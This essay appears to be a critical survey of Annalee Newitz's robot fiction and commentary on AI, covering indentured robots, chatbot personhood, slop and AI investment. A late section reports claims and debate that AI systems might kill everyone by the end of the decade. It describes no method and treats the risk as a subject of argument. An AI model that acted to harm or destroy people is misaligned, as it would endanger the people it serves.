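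Nussbaum also suspected the novel's economy didn't make sense. She thought the chase was the weakest part, because Jack goes through the same cycle of guilt and resolve every time she appears, but admired the treatment of the bots. In *Degrees of Ownership* (2017), Lee Mandelo praised Newitz for refusing an easy ending. Med publishes a cure for the addiction, but Zaxy forces the removal of the paper accusing it, and indenture goes on as before. The victories are private, such as Threezed's first job that isn't indentured. The novel won a Lambda Literary Award, which honors LGBTQ writing, and was a finalist for the Nebula, which science fiction writers give one another.

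### Paladin and Eliasz

Critics disagreed more about the relationship between Paladin and Eliasz than about the novel's economics. Eliasz becomes aroused while with Paladin at a shooting range and, because he takes Paladin for male, he is ashamed and insults her. When he learns that Paladin's brain came from a woman, he asks whether he may call Paladin "she". Bots have no sense of gender, and Paladin agrees because it will make things easier for him. They become lovers while her attachment software is still running.

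Mandelo writes that Paladin, "in a sense, cannot consent," and finds this discomfort useful. He expects some nonbinary readers to recognize what it is like to accept the wrong pronoun for a partner's sake. He also credits Eliasz with asking permission as far as he can, and with buying out Paladin's contract so she can decide freely about him. Nussbaum is less forgiving. She thinks Eliasz never understands the person he claims to love, and she suspects that Newitz wanted her to like the romance more than she did. She sides with Threezed, who remarks that every master enjoys having sex with a slave.

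Threezed is talking about Jack, who rescues him from his owner. He offers to repay her with sex, and she can't tell whether he wants this or whether his school trained him to offer. She accepts anyway and gradually persuades herself that his feelings are real. Harrison thinks Eliasz treats Paladin better than Jack treats Threezed. He is right, which is uncomfortable because Jack is the one who has spent decades fighting corporate property.

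Nussbaum's objection applies most strongly to the ending, in which Paladin and Eliasz leave for Mars together. Paladin has her autonomy by then, so going with him is the freest choice she has ever made. But her feelings for him started as a feature her manufacturer installed to benefit its customers. Newitz doesn't resolve this, and readers who find the ending romantic have to overlook much of what came before it.

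### A drone without an owner

"When Robot and Crow Saved East St. Louis" (2018), a short story first published in *Slate*, is about a robot whose owner disappears. Robot, a public health drone shaped like a pale blue egg, flies around St. Louis asking people to cough into tissues so it can test them for disease. Robot continues its rounds after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention loses its budget and abandons it. According to Writing Atlas, Robot befriends a flock of crows and a human scientist, and together they fight an outbreak.

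The owner here is a public agency, and it does wrong through neglect. Robot loses its owner but doesn't become free in the way Paladin eventually does. It keeps doing the job its makers gave it because they also made it care about the job. Newitz has said that Robot's programmed emotions make it the equivalent of an abuse victim, a much darker view than the story's tone suggests. They had told Carroll something similar about any human-level AI that could not change its own mind.

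Janelle Shane, who writes about the strange mistakes of machine-learning systems, responded to the story in an essay, "No Robot Like Robot", which Issues in Science and Technology's *Future Tense Fiction* lists beside it. She found Robot charming but "improbably successful". A drone trained to talk to people about coughs would ordinarily be helpless outside its training data, but Robot adapts to new situations and learns the language of crows. A machine that could do this would be an artificial general intelligence, capable of almost any intellectual task, and Shane thought it as magical as a talking mirror in a fairy tale. Robot's language learning seems less far-fetched now than it did in 2018, because a language model can pick up the basics of an obscure human language from a grammar and a word list, though neither exists for the language of crows. Shane's point about the plot still stands,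 since Robot saves the city with abilities that nobody had any reason to give a drone for collecting coughs. The story won the Theodore Sturgeon Award for short science fiction.

Newitz's next novel, *The Future of Another Timeline* (2019), is about feminist time travelers who fight a group of men over the history of women's rights. Robots are not central to the story. The novel won the Sidewise Award for alternate history.

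### A planet with an owner

*The Terraformers* (2023) takes place about 60,000 years from now on Sask-E, a planet owned by the real estate company Verdance. The company's enslaved workers are making it habitable for future buyers. In *Autonomous* the law counts humans and robots as people, and here the people also include cows, cats, moose, naked mole rats and, later, flying trains. Verdance builds both its workers and the ground they live on, so it owns their homes and the air they breathe as well as their bodies, and they have nowhere to go if they quit.

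Long ago, workers whom Verdance had expected to die out went underground and founded a hidden city, Spider. When the company discovers the city and attacks, the residents' allies control the machinery that moves the planet's tectonic plates, so the residents are able to force the company to sign a treaty. Seven hundred years later, a team of planners, one of whom is a cow, has to design public transit for Sask-E. They propose trains that are people and govern themselves. Emerald, the largest landowner, approves the plan without considering what self-government would mean. Nine centuries after that, the trains and a journalist who is a cat find that the approval disqualified Sask-E from being a private planet.

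Here the company has agreed to terms without thinking them through, as users do in Newitz's writing on software licenses. The same old documents show that Emerald charged its customers license fees for public-domain human genome sequences. The residents could answer Emerald's orbital strikes with the tectonic weapon, but they vote against it and apply for recognition as a public government. Newitz imagines large political change here, which they had declined to do in *Autonomous*, but it takes some 1,600 years and relies on a threat that few workers could make. The novel was a Nebula finalist. Mark Athitakis of the *Los Angeles Times* liked its optimism but found the prose cluttered.

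### Robots who run a restaurant

Alta Journal places both novels in the same loose timeline as *Automatic Noodle* (2025), a novella set in San Francisco in 2064. California has won a war of independence from the United States, partly because tens of thousands of robots fought on its side, and has rewarded them with a few civil rights. They may work and move about freely, but they may not vote, join a union, open a bank account or own a business.

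The four main characters of *Automatic Noodle* are robots who wake up in an abandoned fast-food kitchen, once the front for a cryptocurrency launderer who has fled. According to Publishers Weekly, they must pay off their contracts or be sold as chattel, so they reopen the kitchen without telling the authorities and sell hand-pulled noodles. Hands, the cook, is a pair of arms on a trunk. Cayenne is a soft, octopus-like robot with a sense of taste. Sweetie, built with a pretty white woman's upper half and three wheeled legs, used to be fixed to a customer service kiosk. Staybehind is a soldier who discovers while painting the restaurant that he loves interior decorating. The Hugo Book Club Blog (2025) highlights that the robots run the restaurant as a worker-owned collective, making decisions democratically and sharing the rewards.

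Newitz explains the thinking behind the novella in a newsletter, *Robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics* (2025). They list questions that people usually ask about AI, such as whether robots will take our jobs and how we can make them obey. Newitz considers these nearly the same questions that white Americans asked about Black people under segregation, and says they come from an "ownership class" that wants to control workers while receiving their care. In the novella, Newitz instead explores where robots would want to live, how they would deal with bad memories and how they would alter their bodies. In Worthington (2026), *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz*, Newitz says AI executives describe the machine they hope to build as both a god that will rescue humanity and a product they will own and sell. Newitz decided to take the executives at their word and work out what life would be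 like for the product.

Newitz's fiction about robots draws mainly on the history of immigrants in California. In Gazetteer SF's *Do androids dream of biang biang noodles?*, Newitz calls the robots "purely a metaphor", since no real ones resemble them. California recruited Chinese, Filipino and Mexican workers, then passed laws against them and broke their unions. Newitz sees the same hypocrisy in badly wanting artificial people to exist but wanting them to have no rights.

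The metaphor works well for the laws but less well for the robots' minds. No company designs an immigrant's desires, but a robot's makers have to give it some, so they face a version of the question about obedience that Newitz dismisses. *Autonomous* was tougher on this point, treating a pill that makes people love their work as a horror. In *Automatic Noodle*, the happy ending is that four machines built for labor discover they love working. Newitz would presumably reply, as they told Worthington, "There's nothing bad about work. The problem is when work is coercive." Staybehind supports this, since nobody built him to care about curtains. But Hands is a kitchen robot who turns out to enjoy cooking, and in 2017 Newitz might have asked whether he was programmed to enjoy it.

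Customers find the restaurant through a delivery app, which people who hate robots flood with bad reviews complaining that the noodles aren't "authentic". Newitz told Lamar (2025), in the interview *In “Automatic Noodle,” The Robots Run The Restaurant*, that the word is a "gatekeeping tool", which a dominant culture uses to decide what other people may cook. The robots could never pass as authentic, so they would rather be automatic. Unlike the holder of an indenture, the app doesn't own the robots, but it can ruin them by leaving their restaurant out of a search for noodles. Newitz compares the reviews to real bombing, which is a stretch even though they concede that the reviews are less violent, and they don't need the comparison to make their simpler point that a low rating can destroy a small business with nobody to appeal to.

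Critics mostly enjoyed the novella *Automatic Noodle* as comfort reading. *Automatic for the Robots*, a mixed review in Book and Film Globe, describes the robots as lovable but the story as "somewhat twee". The Hugo Book Club Blog thought some of the plot lines could have filled a longer book. In 2026 the novella was a finalist for the field's two best-known awards, the Nebula (Gizmodo) and the Hugo (LAcon V, 2026), but lost both to Amal El-Mohtar's *The River Has Roots*.

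Newitz also edited *We Will Rise Again* (2025), an anthology about protest and resistance, with Karen Lord and Malka Older. It won the 2026 Locus Award for best anthology. Their latest novel, *A Wall Is Also a Road*, came out in October 2026. Newitz's *Excerpt* (2026) introduces its hero, Gardenpath, an alien amoeba and graduate student who lands on a remote planet and is about to discover that life can have more than one cell. Newitz has also begun a sequel to *Automatic Noodle*. They told Madrigal and Sloan in *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz* that it is titled *Noodle Union* and will deal with California politics.

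## What has Newitz argued as a science writer and columnist?

Newitz wrote the novels while working as a journalist. In December 2015, days after leaving Gawker, they became tech culture editor at Ars Technica, a technology news site. New America, a Washington think tank, still listed them under that title after *Autonomous* came out in September 2017, and an undated biography from the radio program Science Friday lists them as editor-at-large. They had apparently left the staff by mid-2019, when a biography on the fiction podcast Escape Pod mentioned Ars Technica only as one of the places that had published their work.

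By then Newitz was a contributing opinion writer at *The New York Times* and wrote a monthly column about the future for *New Scientist*. Starlog's masthead now lists the *Times* among their past jobs, but the *New Scientist* column was still running in September 2026, according to Nerds of Feather's *Six Books with Annalee Newitz* (2026). In March 2018, Newitz and Anders started *Our Opinions Are Correct*, a podcast about how science fiction relates to real science and politics. It comes out every two weeks and has won three Hugo Awards.

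### *Sunspring*

In June 2016 Newitz reported for Ars Technica on *Sunspring*, a short science fiction film with a script generated by a neural network. Ross Goodwin, a researcher at New York University, trained the network on a few dozen science fiction screenplays. It learned which letters tend to follow which, then produced new dialogue and stage directions. The director Oscar Sharp shot the script for a festival contest that gave teams 48 hours to make a film. Most of the lines make little sense, and one stage direction has a character standing in the stars and sitting on the floor at the same time. The actors' interpretation of the script as a love triangle nearly works.

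Newitz noticed that everyone in the interview, themself included, kept switching between "he" and "it" when talking about the program, called Benjamin. Sharp even sounded sorry for letting it down by misreading its directions. Today's chatbots are first trained in much the same way, to predict what comes next, but with vastly more text and computing power, and people are now far more inclined to treat them as people.

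### Extinction, cities and propaganda

Newitz put *Autonomous* aside to write *Scatter, Adapt, and Remember: How Humans Will Survive a Mass Extinction* (2013). A mass extinction wipes out at least three quarters of all species in a geologically short time. Newitz argues that humanity can survive the next one, because life has survived several and left clues about how. One clue is *Lystrosaurus*, a squat, pig-like relative of the mammals that lived through the worst extinction on record, about 252 million years ago, and then spread across much of the world. It burrowed, and it may have coped unusually well with thin, dusty air. The "remember" in the title refers to gray whales, which still follow their old migration routes after whalers almost exterminated them.

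The evidence supports a weaker claim than the subtitle makes. Nobody could have predicted that *Lystrosaurus* would survive, and many other animals with useful habits died out. Humanity would also survive as a species if only a few thousand people were left, living in tunnels. Newitz aims for much more than that, proposing, for example, cities that can withstand disasters and grow their own food, and the fossils provide little evidence about such proposals.

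In *Four Lost Cities: A Secret History of the Urban Age* (2021), Newitz argues that people usually abandon cities slowly and on purpose, when bad government and environmental problems occur together. At Angkor, the capital of the Khmer Empire in what is now Cambodia, hundreds of thousands of people depended on a network of canals and reservoirs. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, long droughts alternated with violent monsoons that broke the canals, and the rulers couldn't keep up with the repairs. The court moved south, and other residents left over generations. Monks stayed at the temple of Angkor Wat, so Cambodians still knew about the city when French explorers later claimed to have discovered it.

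Pompeii does not fit this theory well, because a volcano destroyed it within two days. Newitz uses it mainly to show what survivors do after a disaster. The historian Steven Tuck traced family names from Pompeii to nearby towns, where many refugees had resettled.

In *Stories Are Weapons: Psychological Warfare and the American Mind* (2024), Newitz argues that Americans took propaganda methods developed for use against military enemies, such as lies, scapegoating and threats of violence, and used them on each other in fights over race, gender and schools. One of the book's main figures is Paul Linebarger, who wrote a standard handbook, *Psychological Warfare* (1948), and published science fiction as Cordwainer Smith. Newitz thinks the two jobs required the same skill, since a propagandist and a novelist both have to build a world that a stranger will believe in.

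On their website Newitz quotes *The New York Times* calling the book "skillful at elucidating such a tangled, morally contentious history." The history is the better half of the book. Newitz is less convincing when extending a military term to domestic argument and applying it to *The Bell Curve* (1994), which linked inequality in America to differences in intelligence and suggested that genes might partly explain the gaps between races. A military operation has a commander and an objective, but people who write a harmful book may simply believe what they wrote. If sincere argument counts as an attack, the term covers almost any persuasion that hurts someone, and Newitz's opponents can apply it to Newitz too. Newitz wants Americans to disarm psychologically, but telling people that their opinions are weapons may make that harder.

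Newitz is now writing a history of parties and celebrations in the ancient world. For research, they visited Sogdian sites in Central Asia. The Sogdians were merchants who dominated the Silk Road from the fifth to the eighth century, and their paintings seem to include instructions for drinking games.

### Slop

Newitz's harshest comments about existing AI are about "slop", the popular word for wrong, weird or ugly AI-generated content. In a December *New Scientist* column, *This year we were drowning in a sea of slick, nonsensical AI slop*, Newitz (2025) wrote that slop had "rotted nearly every platform on the internet" and was rotting people's minds too. To support the claim about minds, Newitz cited an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote unaided.

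That study doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It had 54 participants and measured them while they were writing, when anyone who hands most of the work to a program will think less. The researchers asked journalists not to describe the result as "brain rot."

The claim about platforms is stronger, though an article in Scientific American offers a historical counterargument. After Gutenberg, printers flooded Britain with chapbooks and ballads that sold for pennies. Some of this writing was drivel, but much of it entertained and educated people who seldom saw an expensive book, and it inspired Shakespeare and Coleridge. This is a fair warning against judging a medium by its worst products, but people wrote those ballads, and readers knew it. Newitz's complaint, which they had already made in the 2024 column on Ashley Madison, is that readers can no longer tell whether they are dealing with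 a person.

In a 2026 conversation with Madrigal and Sloan, Newitz said they expected a backlash in which people would gather in bars, libraries and schools and trust things they could hold. If Newitz hands someone a scribbled, cut-up zine, the reader knows who made it. Madrigal agreed that meeting in person has gained value, but pointed out that a printed page can come from an AI too. The reader can therefore trust the zine mostly because they have met Newitz, rather than because it is on paper.

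Newitz also speculated in the interview that language models may write so easily because "language is no big deal", and something else makes humans special. They drew on archaeology, saying that ancient civilizations that left writing are often harder to understand than those that didn't, because the writing distracts scholars from everyone who had no part in it. A king could pay scribes, and powerful Romans could write nasty things about freed slaves and sex workers, who rarely got to answer.

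This shows that written records are biased, not that language is unimportant. Newitz was also too quick to describe what the models do as "sentence completion or whatever" and to call them stochastic parrots. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors coined that phrase for systems that string words together by probability, with no grasp of meaning. A system may work by completing sentences, but that is a poor guide to what it can do. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, and he had found it with AI.

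Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, admired Alpöge's announcement because a person had plainly written it. He found the growing amount of AI-generated text in AI companies' own publications oddly smooth, and complained that hardly anyone signs it. He and Newitz object to machine prose for much the same reason, which doesn't depend on the machines being unintelligent.

### Chatbots as people

Newitz calls themself a "ruthless anthropomorphizer" who could feel compassion for a microphone, and considers this a flaw in a science writer. But they feel little for ChatGPT. In the 2026 interview, they said they weren't convinced that today's language models are people, but that everyone should be thinking about what happens if some turn out to be. In that case, Newitz said, selling them would reinvent slavery.

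They had made the same conditional argument in their newsletter in June 2025. If AI people emerged now, Newitz wrote, they would be oppressed, and the word "superintelligence" already reduces them to a function that somebody can sell. Newitz added that companies do not deign to call such beings people. This was a little unfair to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Two months earlier, it had announced a research program on the welfare of its models, though a company can study a model's welfare and still sell it.

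The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would rather stop the machines from seeming human. In a *New York Times* report excerpted by FlowingData, he calls the wish for humanlike machines a "zombie idea" and objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person. When ChatGPT refuses a request, he wants the message to state that OpenAI designed it to refuse, so that users know who is responsible. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, agrees with him. Their worry applies to Newitz, because a reader who pictures a chatbot as a captive worker may forget to ask who decided what it would do. But changing the pronouns wouldn't settle whether a system has experiences, and would only make people less likely to wonder about it.

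Newitz objects to obedience as a design goal for the same reason. On a podcast in February 2024, they called Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics "a recipe for enslavement." The laws require a robot to protect humans, then to obey them, and only then to preserve itself. Newitz said the laws had become almost dogma in AI research as well as science fiction, even though Asimov wrote his stories to show them failing. Newitz also doubted that anyone could turn ethics into code.

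Newitz is right about most of the stories but probably wrong about the research. Engineers rarely try to write a complete code of conduct for a language model. They train it on examples and on people's ratings of its answers, partly because they accept that nobody can specify good behavior in advance. This answers the complaint about code but not the one about enslavement, because training a person to want to obey is no better than ordering them to, as *Autonomous* illustrates.

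### Money and power

Newitz formed their views on AI companies before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *The singularity is officially over* (2022), an issue of their newsletter The Hypothesis, came out twelve days before the release. It reprinted part of a *New Scientist* column about *The Peripheral*, a television series based on William Gibson's novel. The show's characters live through or after the "Jackpot", a series of human-caused disasters that kills most of the population. The rich survive and amuse themselves by interfering in the past, where they treat people like figures in a game. Newitz took this as a better forecast than the Singularity, which they had rejected in 2010. They wrote that AI would make "a small number of pseudo-monarchs very rich" rather than begin a new phase of existence.

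The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod objected that "technocracy" was the wrong word for what Newitz blamed, because technocrats are experts who govern, like the engineers and officials in older science fiction, and cyberpunk's heroes were their opposites. Newitz conceded the point and suggested "techno-oligarchy" or "anarcho-capitalism" instead. Either term fits the argument better, because the people Newitz fears would rule through what they own.

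A bigger problem is that Newitz treats the two forecasts as if only one could come true. If AI transforms research and work, its owners will gain more power than they would if it disappointed. People who worry about pseudo-monarchs therefore have good reason to hope the Singularity's believers are wrong, but that worry doesn't justify assuming they are.

Newitz proposed a remedy for social media, though not for AI. In "A Better Internet Is Waiting for Us", a 2019 essay in *The New York Times*, they argued that people should take back responsibility for public space from corporations and algorithms, even if that meant slower conversation. In the 2022 newsletter, written as users were fleeing Twitter, Newitz called for a network run like a public broadcaster, with money from donors and governments, or by a non-profit such as the one behind Wikipedia. The non-profit model now looks safer, because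 Congress withdrew federal funding from American public broadcasting in 2025 and a government could do the same to a social network.

By 2026 Newitz was talking mostly about investment in AI. They put spending on AI in San Francisco at about $200 billion over six years, and wished some of it had gone to public transit or a smart electricity grid. They argued that so much money pushes companies to stuff AI into products where it isn't wanted and sometimes slows people down. They didn't oppose every use of AI. They had heard that Anthropic's tools help programmers, and compared them to a calculator given to someone in the nineteenth century. But they wanted funding for universities to study AI's effects on people, because they thought companies that say they are building humans should consult the humanities.

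Newitz also insists that AI has a body, made of data centers. Customers meet a cheerful voice that seems to come from nowhere, while the data centers, usually in poorer regions, affect the lives and environment of people nearby. Newitz calls this colonial. Sloan replied that a model's real landscape is language, and that the location of the servers doesn't matter to the model. Sloan's is the better account of minds, because a company can copy a model to another building without changing how it behaves. But Newitz's point is about the people who live next to the building, and Sloan agreed that location matters a lot for them.

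The interview's most ambitious claim is about democracy. Madrigal described a belief common among AI workers that people are bad at working things out, so the best way to learn what humans are is to feed everything they have produced into a machine and let it find the patterns. Newitz called this nihilistic and a symptom of a culture drifting toward authoritarianism, in which one central system decides what everyone needs. Sloan traced the attitude to the "bitter lesson", a term from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton made the narrower observation that in chess, Go and speech recognition, general methods with a lot of computing power had beaten programs built on human expertise. A person can accept that and still think voters should make the decisions about buses. However, Newitz has good grounds for saying that no model's prediction of what people want can replace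 asking them.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Newitz has mostly criticized the question "Will AI/robots rise up and destroy us all?" In the June 2025 newsletter, they include it in a list of questions they compare to those white Americans asked under segregation. Elsewhere, Newitz jokes that humans invented robot uprisings to feel like a "worthy adversary for our machines, rather than merely their boring aunties." They give no estimate of the danger in the newsletter or in the 2026 interview, so it is unclear whether they think the danger is very small or just a bad place to start.

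The comparison with segregation explains why some people might enjoy the fear of AI, but it can't show that the fear is false. White Americans were wrong about Black people because of facts about Black people, and finding out whether the fear of AI is wrong requires studying AI systems. A system could also be dangerous without being a person, in which case controlling it would oppress nobody. Newitz's book on extinction doesn't help much here either, because scattering is good protection against an asteroid but less so against a system that could search for survivors.

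Others on the left reached different conclusions in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI thought there was a decent chance that their systems could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, flatly denied that AI would exterminate humanity. But he thought the idea might help a movement against the technology companies, whose conduct he considered bad enough. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, went further and told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Such regulation would restrain the owners Newitz distrusts, so people can take the danger seriously without siding with the companies.

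### *Starlog*

In June 2026 Newitz announced that they would edit a revived *Starlog*. Norman Jacobs and Kerry O'Quinn launched the original in 1976, and it covered science fiction films, television and books for 374 issues before it stopped printing in 2009. Issue 375, which has 100 pages and costs $19.99, reached newsstands on November 13, 2026. Banks (2026), in *‘Starlog’ Magazine Returns as Once-a-Year Print Publication*, reports that Newitz plans one oversized issue a year.

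Like io9, *Starlog* mixes fiction with science. Its website advertises the actor LeVar Burton and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein on *Star Trek*, articles on the politics of *Dune* and on wooden satellites, and a laser scientist who grades the lasers in films. Colangelo (2026), in *The Ultimate Sci-Fi Bible is Back*, also lists soft robotics and farming in orbit. The article's enthusiasm is unsurprising, since it appeared in *Fangoria*, a horror magazine with the same owners as *Starlog*.

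Newitz promised Madrigal and Sloan "no AI slop" and a print-only magazine. They describe its purpose as "hopeful, awe-inspiring, and scientifically grounded explorations of where humanity could go next."
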